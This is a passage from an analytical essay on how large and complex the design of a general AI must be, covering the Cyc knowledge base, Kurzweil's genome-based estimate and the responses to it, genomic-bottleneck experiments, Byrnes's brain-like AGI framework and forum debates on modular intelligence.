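| 1989–91 | About 1 million assertions, 50,000 concepts | 1 million concepts; 10 million facts to begin learning from text |
| 1995 | 1 million assertions and 100,000 concepts in the new language, 100 person-years | |
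| 2001 | 1.5 million assertions | 100 million assertions to match a typical person |
| 2015 | 15 million assertions | 95 per cent of the way to learning by itself |
| 2022 | 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years, $200 million | |

Most of these figures come from interviews and papers that Liu collected. The target of a million concepts came from a meeting where several people estimated the number in different ways. Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing, multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 concepts each and got 900,000. Minsky multiplied 200,000 waking hours before age 21 by four new concepts an hour and got 800,000. A third estimate was a million, based on the assumption that each of a trillion brain cells links one pair of concepts (a million times a million is a trillion). The figure of 200,000 words for an educated speaker came from a Japanese dictionary project.

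These estimates agree less closely than they seem to. Twenty-one years contain only 184,000 hours, including sleep. At sixteen waking hours a day and four concepts an hour, Minsky's method gives about 490,000 concepts. The brain has about 90 billion nerve cells rather than a trillion, which lowers the third estimate to 300,000. The word count was only a fifth of the target even without correction. The rate of four concepts an hour and the figure of 30 concepts per article also look like guesses.

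The number of assertions needed was even less certain. According to a 1991 magazine report, Lenat hoped to reach ten million facts by 1994 or 1995, at which point Cyc would learn more easily by reading than from its staff. But according to Liu, the team also said around that time that a million assertions were 0.1 per cent of common sense, and that Cyc would need 10 to 50 per cent to prime the pump. Taken literally, this means 100 to 500 million assertions. By 1995 Cyc had the same million assertions in its new language, after what Lenat estimated as a person-century of work. Lenat described the common sense that Cyc's developers took for granted as a few examples "and a million more like them".

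In 2001 Lenat turned to volunteers on the internet. He predicted that they would enter ten million assertions in 2002 and that Cyc would have 100 million by 2007, as many as a typical person knows. Far too few volunteers came for that. Cyc reached 15 million only around 2015, when Lenat said the pump was 95 per cent primed. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc was "finally ready to go to work". Lenat spoke of its "doneness" and said that most of the knowledge still to be added was specific to fields such as finance or cancer medicine.

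The final count of about 30 million assertions is close to Minsky's guess that humlike reasoning needs a few dozen million items of knowledge. The project took 13 times as much labour as the 1985 plan had estimated, although it produced a larger knowledge base. Output averaged 10,000 assertions per person-year up to 1995 and about 15,000 over the project's whole life, so the work did not become dramatically easier as Cyc grew. Liu finds that the cost per assertion fell from about $5 before 2010 to $0.70 after 2015. Some of this fall could be the benefit Lenat had predicted, since a larger knowledge base offers more to copy from. But by then many new entries came from customers' business rules, which were already written down and are easier to formalise than common sense.

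Assertions also vary too much in difficulty for a total to mean much. A rule took 80 minutes, but in a terrorism database that Cycorp built for the US government, an intelligence specialist with a little training could enter up to 100 assertions an hour, because most of them recorded simple facts, such as the year a group was founded. Thirty million assertions could therefore represent a huge amount of common sense, or a modest amount plus many names and dates.

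### Why Cyc did not start to learn

By 2021 Cyc had more than 25 million assertions. If 15 million was 95 per cent of the amount needed, the full amount was about 16 million, which Cyc had passed. It still could not teach itself by reading. In 2006 a Cycorp system for translating English into Cyc's language produced correct sentences about half the time, and in 2023 people still checked each new entry. This counts against Lenat's claim about how much knowledge would be enough.

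Cyc may still have had too little knowledge, but this explanation can excuse any result. The 2001 target of 100 million assertions supports it, and Cyc would reach that total around 2032 if it kept doubling about every six years, as it did in recent decades. Much of the 30 million may also be specialised knowledge that does not help with reading a newspaper. However, Lenat and colleagues had already allowed in 1985 that a disappointing Cyc might not have reached "the 'knee of the curve'", the point where extra knowledge begins to bring benefits. The threshold has been 10 million, 16 million and perhaps several hundred million at different times, so nobody could say in advance which total would prove them wrong.

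Another explanation is the form in which Cyc stores its knowledge. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023), the creator of Mathematica, admired Cyc as a "magnificent experiment" and thought it showed the need for frameworks beyond logic alone, although he had never managed to use it himself. Cyc's history gives this view some support. In 1985 Lenat and colleagues assumed that AI researchers already understood representation and inference well enough, and that somebody only had to sit down and do the work. Five years later they had replaced their representation. The new language was so expressive that general reasoning in it was very slow, so programmers wrote special-purpose reasoning modules, about 20 by 1990 and eventually more than 1,100. Cycorp switched off the most general module in 2010 because it slowed the system so much.

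None of the estimates allowed for all that software. Lenat and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum later argued that intelligence requires only knowledge, not a sophisticated control structure that researchers have yet to discover. The economist Robin Hanson has likewise defended Cyc's emphasis on content over architecture. Cyc's modules are partly knowledge themselves, since many encode an expert's shortcuts for one kind of problem, but people still had to design them. The 1985 plan also excluded knowledge of what things look like, which some common sense may depend on.

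We also don't know whether the central assumption of 1985 was ever true, because nobody published a test of it. A simple test would have been to encode a random sample of new articles every year and plot how many new common-sense concepts each one needed. The team lost the obvious way to measure this when it stopped working through an encyclopedia, and its move to a private company in 1994 made its results harder to see. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, two researchers sympathetic to Lenat's approach, complained in 2015 that no systematic evaluation of Cyc's contents or abilities had appeared, and that outsiders could not tell how much of it was common sense.

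The closest thing to a test comes from a medical project. From 2007 Cycorp worked with the Cleveland Clinic on a system that answers researchers' questions about heart operations, such as which patients had received a certain type of valve. Lenat said in 2019 that the system needed 120,000 new assertions, or 0.5 per cent of the knowledge base, and that 95 per cent of the assertions Cyc used to answer the questions were already there. If so, much general knowledge was reusable, as he had predicted. But the 95 per cent figure is Lenat's own, and it measures how often Cyc used old entries, while the 1985 forecast was about how many new ones a subject would require. For one branch of medicine, 120,000 isn't a small number. That total also doesn't show how many of the new entries were common sense and how many were medical facts, which were not forecast to tail off.

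The most serious objection is that, contrary to Cyc's premise, a machine does not need a large stock of hand-entered knowledge before it can learn. Lenat rejected neural networks for forty years because he believed that learning happens only at the edge of what one already knows. He called the hope of training one from nothing a wish for a "free lunch". One of his favourite tests was a pair of sentences in which city councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence or because "they" advocated it. A reader needs common sense to see that "they" means the councillors in the first sentence and the demonstrators in the second, and Lenat thought only a system like Cyc would have it. As late as 2020 he pointed to language models' poor scores on a large collection of such puzzles. Later models, which start training from random parameters, solve most of them.

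The computer scientist Richard Sutton has argued that methods that learn eventually overtake knowledge that people build in. Cyc illustrates this well, and language models showed that hand entry is unnecessary by acquiring common sense from text. But Cyc leaves open whether Lenat's approach could also have worked with enough hand entry, because there are doubts about what its 30 million assertions contain.

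### Liu's verdict and Lenat's defence

Liu's obituary for the project opens with the judgement that Cyc "has failed" (quoted in Tsai, 2025, *Obituary for Cyc*). Liu means that it failed as an attempt to build a general AI system. Cycorp did well as a business, and Lenat said it had always been profitable and had never borrowed. But the uses Liu could find, in banks, hospitals and intelligence agencies, were of a kind that ordinary expert systems and database software also serve, and Liu found nothing to suggest that Cyc's common sense gave it an advantage. Some former employees wrote in an online discussion that programmers often hand-coded the answers Lenat believed Cyc had worked out from general principles, but Liu treats these comments as unverified.

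Cycorp's secrecy weakens the case that Cyc succeeded, but it is weaker evidence that Cyc failed, because customers may have seen abilities that Cycorp never published. Still, Lenat had promised a machine that would read and learn for itself, and a company with such a machine would have had good reason to show it. Liu found no score for Cyc on any public test of language understanding, and only four published examples of English sentences translated into Cyc's language, all of them simple.

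Lenat's last defence of Cyc was a 2023 paper with Gary Marcus, a psychologist and well-known critic of neural networks. They argued that a trustworthy general AI system has to reason in a rich logical language, as Cyc does, and that language models lack this ability. They also admitted that ChatGPT and Google's Bard were often better than Cyc at understanding English, and hoped that such models could translate text into Cyc's language and supply the knowledge it still lacked. After Lenat's death, Marcus wrote in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023* that Cyc was not a ready-made replacement for language models, but that what Lenat attempted, getting machines to represent and reason about common sense, "still must be done". He supported this with mistakes made by the models of 2023. Later models are much better at reasoning, so the argument would need new examples today.

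Liu sees a contradiction in the proposed combination. Lenat had always said that nobody can translate English into a logical language without common sense, and that a network trained from nothing cannot have any. So either the networks already have the common sense that Cyc was supposed to provide, or they can't do the translation and the plan fails. A defender could answer that the networks need only be right most of the time, because Cyc could check their translations against its existing knowledge and reject those that make no sense. This is a reasonable division of work, but it changes the purpose of the knowledge base, which would no longer have to be large enough for a machine to learn to read. Lenat's targets of ten million facts and more were estimates of that size.

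## Does the human genome limit how complex a mind's design can be?

Lenat had to guess how much a machine must know before it can learn to read. Children also learn to read, and each grows from a single cell with about 750 megabytes of DNA. If that DNA can hold the inherited design of a human mind, the design of an artificial mind may not need to be any larger. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made this argument in an August 2010 talk at the Singularity Summit, a conference on future technology, and converted the estimate into lines of code.

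### From DNA to a million lines

The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each has four possible values and so carries two bits, which makes six billion bits in total. Kurzweil gave this as about 800 million bytes and estimated that removing redundancy and compressing the rest would leave about 50 million. He said about half of that is for the brain, which makes 25 million bytes, or a million lines of code. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski agreed that a million lines may be enough to simulate the brain, according to the press report that the biologist P. Z. Myers quotes in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*.

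The last step implicitly assumes 25 bytes per line. Lines of that length are short but realistic for ordinary source code. However, Kurzweil had already compressed the genome, and compressed code takes up much less space. If a typical line shrinks to about eight bytes, 25 million bytes correspond to three million lines.

The figure of 50 million bytes is also uncertain, because it depends on a judgement about which DNA matters. Ordinary compression programs shrink human DNA by only about a fifth, so getting down to 50 million bytes means discarding most of the sequence on the assumption that it does nothing. Many biologists think that most of the genome has little or no function, so the figure is reasonable.

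The weakest part of Kurzweil's estimate is the assumption that half of the genome's information is for the brain. Most human genes are active somewhere in the brain, but many of them also keep liver and skin cells alive. The brain's share would be much more than half if we counted every gene it uses, and much less if we counted only the genes that no other organ uses. This choice makes little difference to an upper limit. Assigning all 50 million bytes to the brain raises the total to two million lines, and the entire genome without compression comes to thirty million.

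### The dispute of 2010

Myers, who taught at the University of Minnesota, Morris, called the claim that the brain's design is in the genome "utterly false". In his account, the genome holds molecular tools and some conditional logic for using them. The brain takes shape as billions of cells interact, and what each cell does depends on its neighbours and its history. He wrote that the genome is the data and development is the program, so building a brain from the genome would require simulating all of development.

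One of Myers's examples was RHEB, a protein found in the brain. It is a chain of 184 amino acids, and he estimated that Kurzweil's method would allow it about 12 bytes. But RHEB helps control how cells multiply by acting on other proteins, which respond to nutrients and growth signals. Biologists discovered this by experiment, because nobody could calculate it from the sequence. Myers predicted that by 2020 no computer would be able to derive all of an unknown protein's functions from its sequence. He was right, although that year DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the narrower problem of predicting a protein's shape.

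Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work out the brain's design from the genome. He expected researchers to discover the brain's basic principles by studying the brain itself. He thought this would happen within two decades, not one, as the press had reported. He had brought up the genome only to answer people who thought a system comparable to the brain would need trillions of lines of code. He wrote that the genome limits how much information the brain contains before it interacts with its environment. He also wrote that the brain is very repetitive. The cerebellum, which helps with skills such as catching a ball, has about ten billion copies of a module made of four types of neuron, and the cortex has about a billion copies of a more complicated one.

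In a second post, *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers argued that the amount of information at the start of a process does not limit the complexity of the result if later steps add information. Counting the transistors in an Intel chip, he argued, would not show how much information operating systems and computer games need. He also pointed out that every pyramidal neuron, a common type in the cortex, has its own pattern of branches and connections. The genome does not specify these differences, but he thought a brain would not work without them. Myers further complained that Kurzweil had not said how much of the brain researchers understood so far or how they would work out the rest, and that his forecast relied too much on exponential growth.

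Myers's chip comparison shows that the genome does not limit what an adult brain contains, but Kurzweil had not claimed that it does. Operating systems contain more information than the chip because programmers supplied it from outside. To refute Kurzweil's claim about the inherited design, Myers needed to identify an outside source of information for the growing embryo. Interactions between proteins are not such a source, since the genome also determines which proteins there are. Likewise, a program can run for a trillion steps, with every variable affecting every other, and its result will still contain no more information than its text and input combined.

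The neurologist Steven Novella argued in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) that the brain's organisation also depends on its environment. He wrote that a brain "prior to its interaction with the environment" does not exist. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, and binocular vision develops only if both eyes can see. The motor system needs to work against gravity, and the language areas need exposure to language. Novella also objected that the brain does not simply repeat its modules, because each copy has different connections to the rest of the brain and the body. He accepted that the primary visual cortex is close to a regular grid, but he considered it the easiest case. Overall he agreed more with Myers, although he thought Myers had been too harsh and that Kurzweil was partly right about accelerating technology.

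### What the limit covers

Much of this dispute was about what counts as information in the brain. Kolmogorov complexity helps to separate the possible sources. If K stands for the length of the shortest program that produces something, then, up to a fixed constant,

K(brain) ≤ K(genome) + K(machinery that reads the genome) + K(input from the environment) + K(chance events).

The genome contributes at most 750 megabytes. The machinery that reads it is harder to assess, because DNA does nothing outside a cell. An egg cell already contains the molecular machines that turn genes into proteins, which then fold according to the laws of physics. Genes encode most of these machines, so describing them adds little information once the genome is known.

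A programmer, however, has no egg cell to carry out the instructions in DNA, so running them directly would require simulating the chemistry. The laws of chemistry are short to write down, but nobody could compute a whole embryo with them. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so Kurzweil can be right about the amount of information while Myers is right that development would be hopelessly difficult to simulate. A practical program would leave out the chemistry and imitate only its results, such as the rules by which neurons connect. Nobody has shown that those rules would fit into a million lines, so Kurzweil's figure is not strictly a limit on the code people would have to write.

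*The Genomic Code* (2024) describes the genome as a compressed model of the organism, in which genes form a network and regulate one another with varying strength. Evolution compressed the model, and each new individual unpacks it during development. This description suits both sides because there need be no gene for any particular part of the brain, as Myers insisted, but the amount of inherited information is still limited.

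Richard Loosemore (2007) argued on a mailing list about AGI that the environment contributes far more to an adult brain than the genome can. In his view, interaction with the world turns a baby into an adult who can understand the human cognitive system, and anyone who thinks the genome encodes that too has "only 14,000 genes to write it down on". In neural network terms, what a person takes from the environment is learned complexity.

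Novella's examples, light and gravity, are harder to classify, because a baby needs them before it learns anything we would normally call knowledge. But a robot with a body is subject to gravity without anyone having to describe it, and a camera supplies the visual stimulation. Somebody still has to arrange for the right input at the right time, as parents do for a child. Novella therefore showed that Kurzweil's wording was wrong, but his examples add little to the amount that people would have to specify.

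Chance also makes brains more complex, which is one reason identical twins' brains are wired differently. Recording random differences takes a lot of space, but a programmer can generate equally good ones with a single call to a random-number generator. Some of the variety among Myers's pyramidal neurons is probably random. The rest comes from experience, and a learning program would produce it during training.

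### Windows 7 and a million parts

Also in 2010, Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, wrote on Less Wrong that the portion of the genome coding for the brain's architecture is "a lot smaller than Windows 7, bit-wise". This is true, since Windows 7 came on a disc with more than two gigabytes of data, nearly three times the size of the whole uncompressed genome. This seems to imply that programmers have already managed larger projects than the design of a mind.

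But Windows is much longer than it has to be. A comment on *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians* mentions a project that set out to do roughly the work of Windows, Microsoft Office, a web browser and an email program in 20,000 lines, including the compilers. At 25 bytes a line, that is half a megabyte. Kurzweil's 25 million bytes, which exclude redundancy, could therefore hold more design than Windows does.

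Shulman's comparison is more useful for testing the claim that an AGI needs thousands to millions of components. If evolution designed each component separately, the designs must together fit into the genome. The table shows each component's equal share under three versions of the limit.

| Assumed size of the whole design | Lines at 25 bytes | Bytes for each of 1,000 components | Bytes for each of a million components |
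|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million bytes (Kurzweil's share for the brain) | 1 million | 25,000 | 25 |
| 50 million bytes (his compressed genome) | 2 million | 50,000 | 50 |
| 750 million bytes (the genome uncompressed) | 30 million | 750,000 | 750 |

The genome easily has room for a thousand components. At 25,000 bytes each, they could have a thousand lines of code, which is enough for a simple chess program. A million components would get one short line each, which is too little for a chess program or an airline reservation system. Even 750 bytes each would allow only thirty lines, and the genome also has to build the rest of the body. The low end of the range is therefore possible, but a million substantial, separately designed components look impossible.

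Components can share their design, though. If a million of them are variations on a few templates, 25 bytes (200 bits) per component are plenty to record how each one differs, because 200 bits can distinguish more variants than there are atoms in the solar system. The trillions of cells in the human body, for example, all use the same genome.

A genome can also specify a system that forms its parts later, as it learns. Children are born without a circuit for reading, but many adults have a patch of cortex that responds to written words. If most components of an adult mind form through learning, the length of the genome doesn't limit their number. The Less Wrong commenter could then be right about the number of components and Shulman about the size of the design, just as a 600-line program can train a network with 124 million parameters. The genome argument refutes only the view that someone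 has to design a million parts one by one.

### How a short genome can wire a large brain

In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) calculated how many bits the genome would need to list every connection in the brain. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, so naming the target of one connection takes log₂ 10^11, or about 37 bits. At a thousand connections per neuron, the brain has 10^14 connections, and the full list takes 3.7 × 10^15 bits. The genome can hold about one part in 600,000 of this. Zador called this mismatch the genomic bottleneck.

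The genome of the worm *C. elegans* could easily list every one of the animal's 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. The human genome is just thirty times as long, although the human brain has some 300 million times as many neurons. The marbled lungfish has over forty times as much DNA as a person. Genome length is therefore a poor guide to the complexity of a brain's design, and is useful only as an upper limit.

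Zador inferred that the genomes of large animals contain rules for wiring. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size. Real wiring rules must be much richer, because animals inherit elaborate skills. Spiders hatch ready to hunt, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species dig burrows in the style of their biological parents. Zador concluded that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and that even learned behaviour depends on inherited scaffolding. Rats, for example, inherit a tendency to make mental maps, which lets a young rat learn one the first time it explores outside the nest.

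If Zador is right, much of the genome's information about the brain is useful, and a designer who started with a simple general learner would leave out something important. In 2019 he supported this by saying that neural networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense. Language models have since made this example out of date, although they start from random parameters. But Zador had already suggested a way to explain such a success. He proposed that training a network replaces both evolution and individual learning, so a network may need far more data than a child does because it inherits nothing.

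Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether a short set of rules can store a skill. They gave every neuron in a large network a binary label. A much smaller network, called the genomic network, takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of labels generates the large network.

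To find a good genomic network, they trained the large network briefly on its task, then trained the small one to imitate the resulting connections. They used the small network to regenerate the large one and started again. They repeated this cycle 500 times for handwritten digit recognition, then tested the regenerated network without further training.

| Task | Parameters in the large network | Compression | Result with no further training | Result of ordinary training |
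|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% correct |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% correct | 98% correct |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | About 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% correct | 89% correct |
| BeamRider, a video game | 3.3 million | About 3,500-fold | Close to the trained network | |
| Making a simulated cheetah run | | 4.9-fold | Close to the trained network | |

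Random guessing scores 10 per cent on both the digits and the photographs. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated connections in the digit network, its score fell to that level, so the genomic network had stored how the connections were arranged and not just their typical strengths.

With 322-fold compression, the genomic network has 1,973 parameters. At 32 bits per parameter, that is a tenth of a bit for each connection it generates. So dividing a genome equally among the parts of a brain, as in the test of Shulman's comparison, can greatly underestimate how many different parts a short description can produce. However, the connections are not independent, and a million components with nothing in common would not compress this much.

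Even the best of these results falls far short of the 600,000-fold compression that Zador's figures require. Shuvaev and colleagues expect larger networks to compress better, because the labels only need to grow with the logarithm of the number of neurons, but they did not test networks near the size of a brain. Their tasks were also narrow. A genomic network trained on digits did not help with learning to recognise pictures of clothing, though one trained on photographs did help with house numbers. Their method copies what the large network has learned back into the genome, which biological evolution cannot do. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a variant in which the genomic network specifies the probabilities of different connection strengths, leaving some of the wiring to chance, as real development does.

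*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports a similar result for networks with feedback loops, which can remember earlier inputs. Networks generated from a compressed description did as well as directly trained ones on two memory tasks. In the directly trained networks, however, the connections within each module were harder to compress for the easier task than for the harder one. It is therefore risky to infer the length of a mind's design from how difficult its tasks seem.

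### How much of the design would an AGI need?

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has tried to work out which parts of the brain's design an engineer would have to copy. In *Two subsystems*, part of a series on brain-like AGI that he revised in January 2026, he argues that more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. This learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and the cerebellum, produces useless output at first, like a network with random parameters, and improves with experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, is the steering subsystem, which contains innate reflexes and drives and sends the learning subsystem its rewards. A squirrel's cortex learns to do what squirrels need largely because its steering subsystem rewards different things from ours.

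Byrnes compares the innate circuits to what programmers call business logic, the part of a program that handles specific requirements, such as which form to attach to a tax return in Texas. The genome has to include separate entries for getting goosebumps when cold, vomiting, backing away from a precipice, and many other responses. He thinks an AGI could do without most of them. It would probably need a drive to be curious, at least early in training, and perhaps a tendency to attend to people and their language. It would not need hunger or a fear of spiders. Byrnes argues it would not need human social instincts either, since some sociopaths lack several of them and are still highly competent.

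In a 2020 Less Wrong discussion, Byrnes estimated the size of part of the design. A programmer who already knew the cortex's learning algorithm would mainly need a list of the innate connections between regions and the settings for each region. His "wild guess" was a few kilobytes, and he had very low confidence in it. At 25 bytes a line, that is one or two hundred lines, or about a five-thousandth of Kurzweil's limit. The guess excludes the algorithm itself and the innate circuits, so it is not an estimate for a whole AGI.

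A small brain region with many specialized circuits may need a longer description than a large region that repeats the same circuits. The cortex and cerebellum contain most of the brain's neurons, but the hypothalamus and brainstem contain the greatest variety of neuron types. The steering subsystem could therefore take up most of the brain's share of the genome, and the estimate for an AGI depends on how much of that subsystem is optional. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, published in Asterisk, is by an admirer of Byrnes's synthesis who had suggested in 2016 that evolution built many specific training signals for different parts of the cortex. If general intelligence depends on many of those signals, the necessary design is longer than Byrnes expects.

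A system that learns from scratch need not have a simple design. Byrnes says in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* that its architecture could be simple or "incredibly complicated", because the definition requires only that the system starts out useless and improves. His case for a short design also depends on the claim that the cortex uses much the same learning algorithm everywhere. Byrnes (2025) makes this claim in *Foom & Doom 1* and considers the algorithm the secret of human intelligence. One reader answered that the cortex seems to do roughly what language models already do, so whatever these models lack is more likely to be in the innate circuits.

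### A short design can be hard to find

Even if Kurzweil was right that a million lines are enough, somebody still has to find the right million, as a Less Wrong commenter objected in 2010. At 25 bytes per line, a million lines take up 25 million bytes, and there are about 10^60,000,000 possible files of that length. Even a 200-line program is one of about 10^12,000 possible files of its length. Karpathy's *microgpt* fits the basic method of training a language model into 200 lines, but researchers worked on neural networks for decades before anyone could have written it.

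A long project can be easier than a short one if people know how to do each step. Cyc's 30 million assertions took 2,000 person-years, but once Lenat's staff had settled on a language, they could always write the next one. People can't work line by line like this on a learning algorithm that is still unknown.

Programmers do not search blindly, and neither did evolution, which kept partial solutions that helped animals survive. But evolution had hundreds of millions of years and, in Zador's phrase, "countless quadrillions" of individuals on which to test them. We can't tell from the genome's length how much of this effort programmers would have to repeat. They can copy some of the results from the brain, as Kurzweil intended, and test ideas much faster than evolution did.

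Byrnes expects copying to help a great deal. He wrote in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished* that understanding the brain well enough to build something like it is "dramatically easier" than understanding it completely. He compares the easier task to knowing how to train an image-recognition network. But in *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he calls the brain's method a "yet-to-be-invented" form of reinforcement learning that plans with its own model of the world. In January 2026 he thought researchers could plausibly work out the learning subsystem within a decade or two, though it might take longer.

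The scenario Byrnes defends in *Foom & Doom 1* depends on the difference between a short design and an easy one. In it, a small team with little computing power builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months. The design must be short enough for a small team to write, yet hard enough to find that the rest of the industry has missed it. One objection is that someone would already have found such a powerful method. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely turn out to depend on a breakthrough that people could have made many years earlier, but he offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and a new shape of baseball bat that appeared in 2025. These examples are weak support for his case, because far fewer people were looking for either than are looking for better AI methods.

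## Does general intelligence need a few mechanisms or thousands of parts?

The number of separate mechanisms in a design partly determines how hard it is to find. A small group might discover all the mechanisms of general intelligence if there are only a few. If there are thousands with little in common, any single discovery would bring only a little progress, but a large organisation could divide up the work.

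### A thousand components or a thousand species

The Less Wrong commenter komponisto expected AGI to take thousands to millions of narrow components. Komponisto compared building it to colonising Mars, or maybe Pluto, and thought it was a century or two away. Komponisto thought that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and most of his colleagues at the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI, saw AGI as more like a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, which a few people might solve with one insight. Another commenter objected that engineers can divide a Mars mission into rockets, fuel and life support, but nobody knew how to divide up AGI. Komponisto proposed dividing it into the narrow components.

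Yudkowsky set aside a million components as too many for the genome and asked what would happen once a thousand existed, "besides 'then a miracle occurs'". Komponisto replied that the machine could play chess, walk, book flights and do so many other things that its total effect on the world would match a person's. An earlier version with 900 components would be no more than a "chess-playing, web-searching squirrel".

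The squirrel is an odd prediction from komponisto, who suspected that narrow and general AI differ only in degree. If so, a machine with 90 per cent of the parts should have about 90 per cent of the ability. It could fall far short if the last hundred components use all the others. But then the connections between components matter as much as their number, and komponisto had not described any connections. A list of abilities also doesn't explain how the machine would cope with a task that is not on the list.

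Yudkowsky then asked whether a thousand species with a thousand different abilities would equal a human if they cooperated, and if not, what was missing. Another commenter mentioned the archer fish, which shoots down insects with water, and the chameleon, which moves its eyes independently, and asked how such skills could add up to reading. Komponisto thought the species could equal a human if a powerful enough "optimization process" controlled how they cooperated. A commenter called WrongBot thought this looked circular, because it seemed to put an intelligence in charge of the parts. Komponisto explained that the process was whatever built the machine, such as programmers or natural selection, and could work by trial and error.

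That removes the circularity, and evolution did produce brains in this way. But it only identifies who or what would find the right arrangement, not what the arrangement is. Yudkowsky's question is also a weaker objection than it looks, because natural selection never fitted the archer fish's aim to the chameleon's eyes. If a team of animals failed, we would learn little about parts designed to work together.

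Komponisto's evidence was the human brain, which seemed to consist of many specialised modules. Komponisto also wrote that intelligence inevitably happens when you string "zillions of neurons" together under some optimisation pressure. This describes the training of a large neural network fairly well, but it is a reason to expect a large system rather than one with many different kinds of parts.

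### Joining specialists together

*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 post on the same forum, examines how well specialists work once somebody connects them, which komponisto had left out. In its toy model, a system scores from 0 to 100 on each of three abilities, and its power is the product of the three scores. The first three systems in the table take equal effort to build. The fourth joins two specialists that interfere with each other. The last row shows what joining them without loss would give.

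| System | Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Partly specialised | 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Specialist | 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |
| Two specialists, badly joined | 21 | 21 | 5 | 2,205 |
| Two specialists, perfectly joined | 100 | 100 | 5 | 50,000 |

The badly joined pair is weaker than a single specialist, although it took twice the effort. The numbers are invented, so they aren't evidence about real systems, but they show how much an estimate based on components can depend on how well the components are connected.

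One reader thought the weighted majority algorithm already solved the problem. It gives every forecasting program an equal vote at first, reduces the vote of any program that makes a mistake, and follows the weighted majority. This works when all the programs answer the same question. The author replied that the difficulty is combining programs from different fields, such as one that handles people and one that predicts share prices. For example, someone planning a voyage like Columbus's has to divide their time between courting royalty for money, inspecting ships and testing the crew. A specialist can advise on each task, but something still has to weigh the advice to decide how to divide the time.

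Another reader suggested that the nearest thing to a general intelligence module might be a "skill acquisition module", which is not itself intelligent but produces a specialised module for each new field. This would answer Yudkowsky's question better than komponisto did, since a machine with such a module could handle tasks that nobody had listed. It also changes the estimate, because people would have to design only the module that makes the others, and the thousands of specialised modules would be learned complexity.

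### Yudkowsky's five levels

Eight years before he asked these questions, Yudkowsky had argued that intelligence is complex, though the questions might suggest he thought it was simple. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he called it "the complex expression of a complex set of principles". He argued that the brain consists of many specialised subsystems that depend on one another. He compared them to the heart, which supplies the rest of the body with oxygen rather than serving one task such as running down prey, so removing it would do far more than slow a runner down. On this view, a mind with 900 of its thousand parts might not work at all, so Yudkowsky could have explained komponisto's squirrel more easily than komponisto could.

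He accused AI researchers of "physics envy", meaning the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence as a few equations explain the motion of the planets. In project after project, they had tested a single idea, such as logic or parallel processing, then dropped it and started again.

His own description has five levels, each built from those below it. The lowest is code, which in a brain corresponds to neurons. Sensory modalities, such as sight and hearing, come next and also produce mental images. Concepts are patterns that the mind extracts from experience and can apply to those images. A thought combines several concepts for a single use, much as a sentence combines words. Deliberation, the top level, is a sequence of thoughts used to explain, predict or plan.

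Moving a sofa through a narrow doorway would use all five. Neurons fire, and the visual system forms a picture of the sofa in the doorway. The concept "too wide" fits this picture. The thought "if we stand the sofa on its end, it will go through" combines several concepts and changes the picture. A series of such thoughts leads to a plan.

A program that starts at the level of concepts would have words but no picture to check them against. For this reason Yudkowsky thought that semantic networks, which represent each concept as a labelled point with links to other points, had done AI research a lot of harm. He also warned against leaving out parts of the human design that look unnecessary. Studies of brain damage suggested that the machinery for recognising faces also helps people acquire other kinds of fine visual expertise. If so, a designer who left it out because recognising faces seems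 a peculiarly human need would lose a more general ability.

He gave no total number of parts, and the five levels are not a count of them. He thought an AI project could begin with a crude version of every necessary subsystem, designed to fit together, and that this "complete but imbecilic mind" could then help build the rest. So he could consider intelligence complicated and still believe that a small group might start the project. But he added that even a crude mind might need a tremendous amount of machinery.

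Language models are evidence against part of this. The smallest GPT-2 network has twelve layers of identical design and gets whatever abilities it has from training on one task, predicting the next token. Much larger networks with essentially the same design can plan, explain and write programs, although nobody built separate subsystems for concepts or deliberation. Yudkowsky acknowledged in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023) that stacking more layers had gone further than he expected. His claim that a working mind has many interdependent parts may still be true of the trained network, but training would have produced those parts.

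### Modules in the human mind

Yudkowsky took much of his case from Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, who argued that evolution has no particular tendency to produce simple and general designs. Their view, now known as massive modularity, is that the mind consists mostly of mechanisms specialised for problems our ancestors faced, such as finding food, choosing mates and avoiding predators. In 1995 they compared the mind to a confederation of "hundreds or thousands" of dedicated computers. They reasoned that these problems have different solutions, since the signs of good food don't help in choosing a mate, and that a learner with no built-in guidance would have far too many possibilities to consider.

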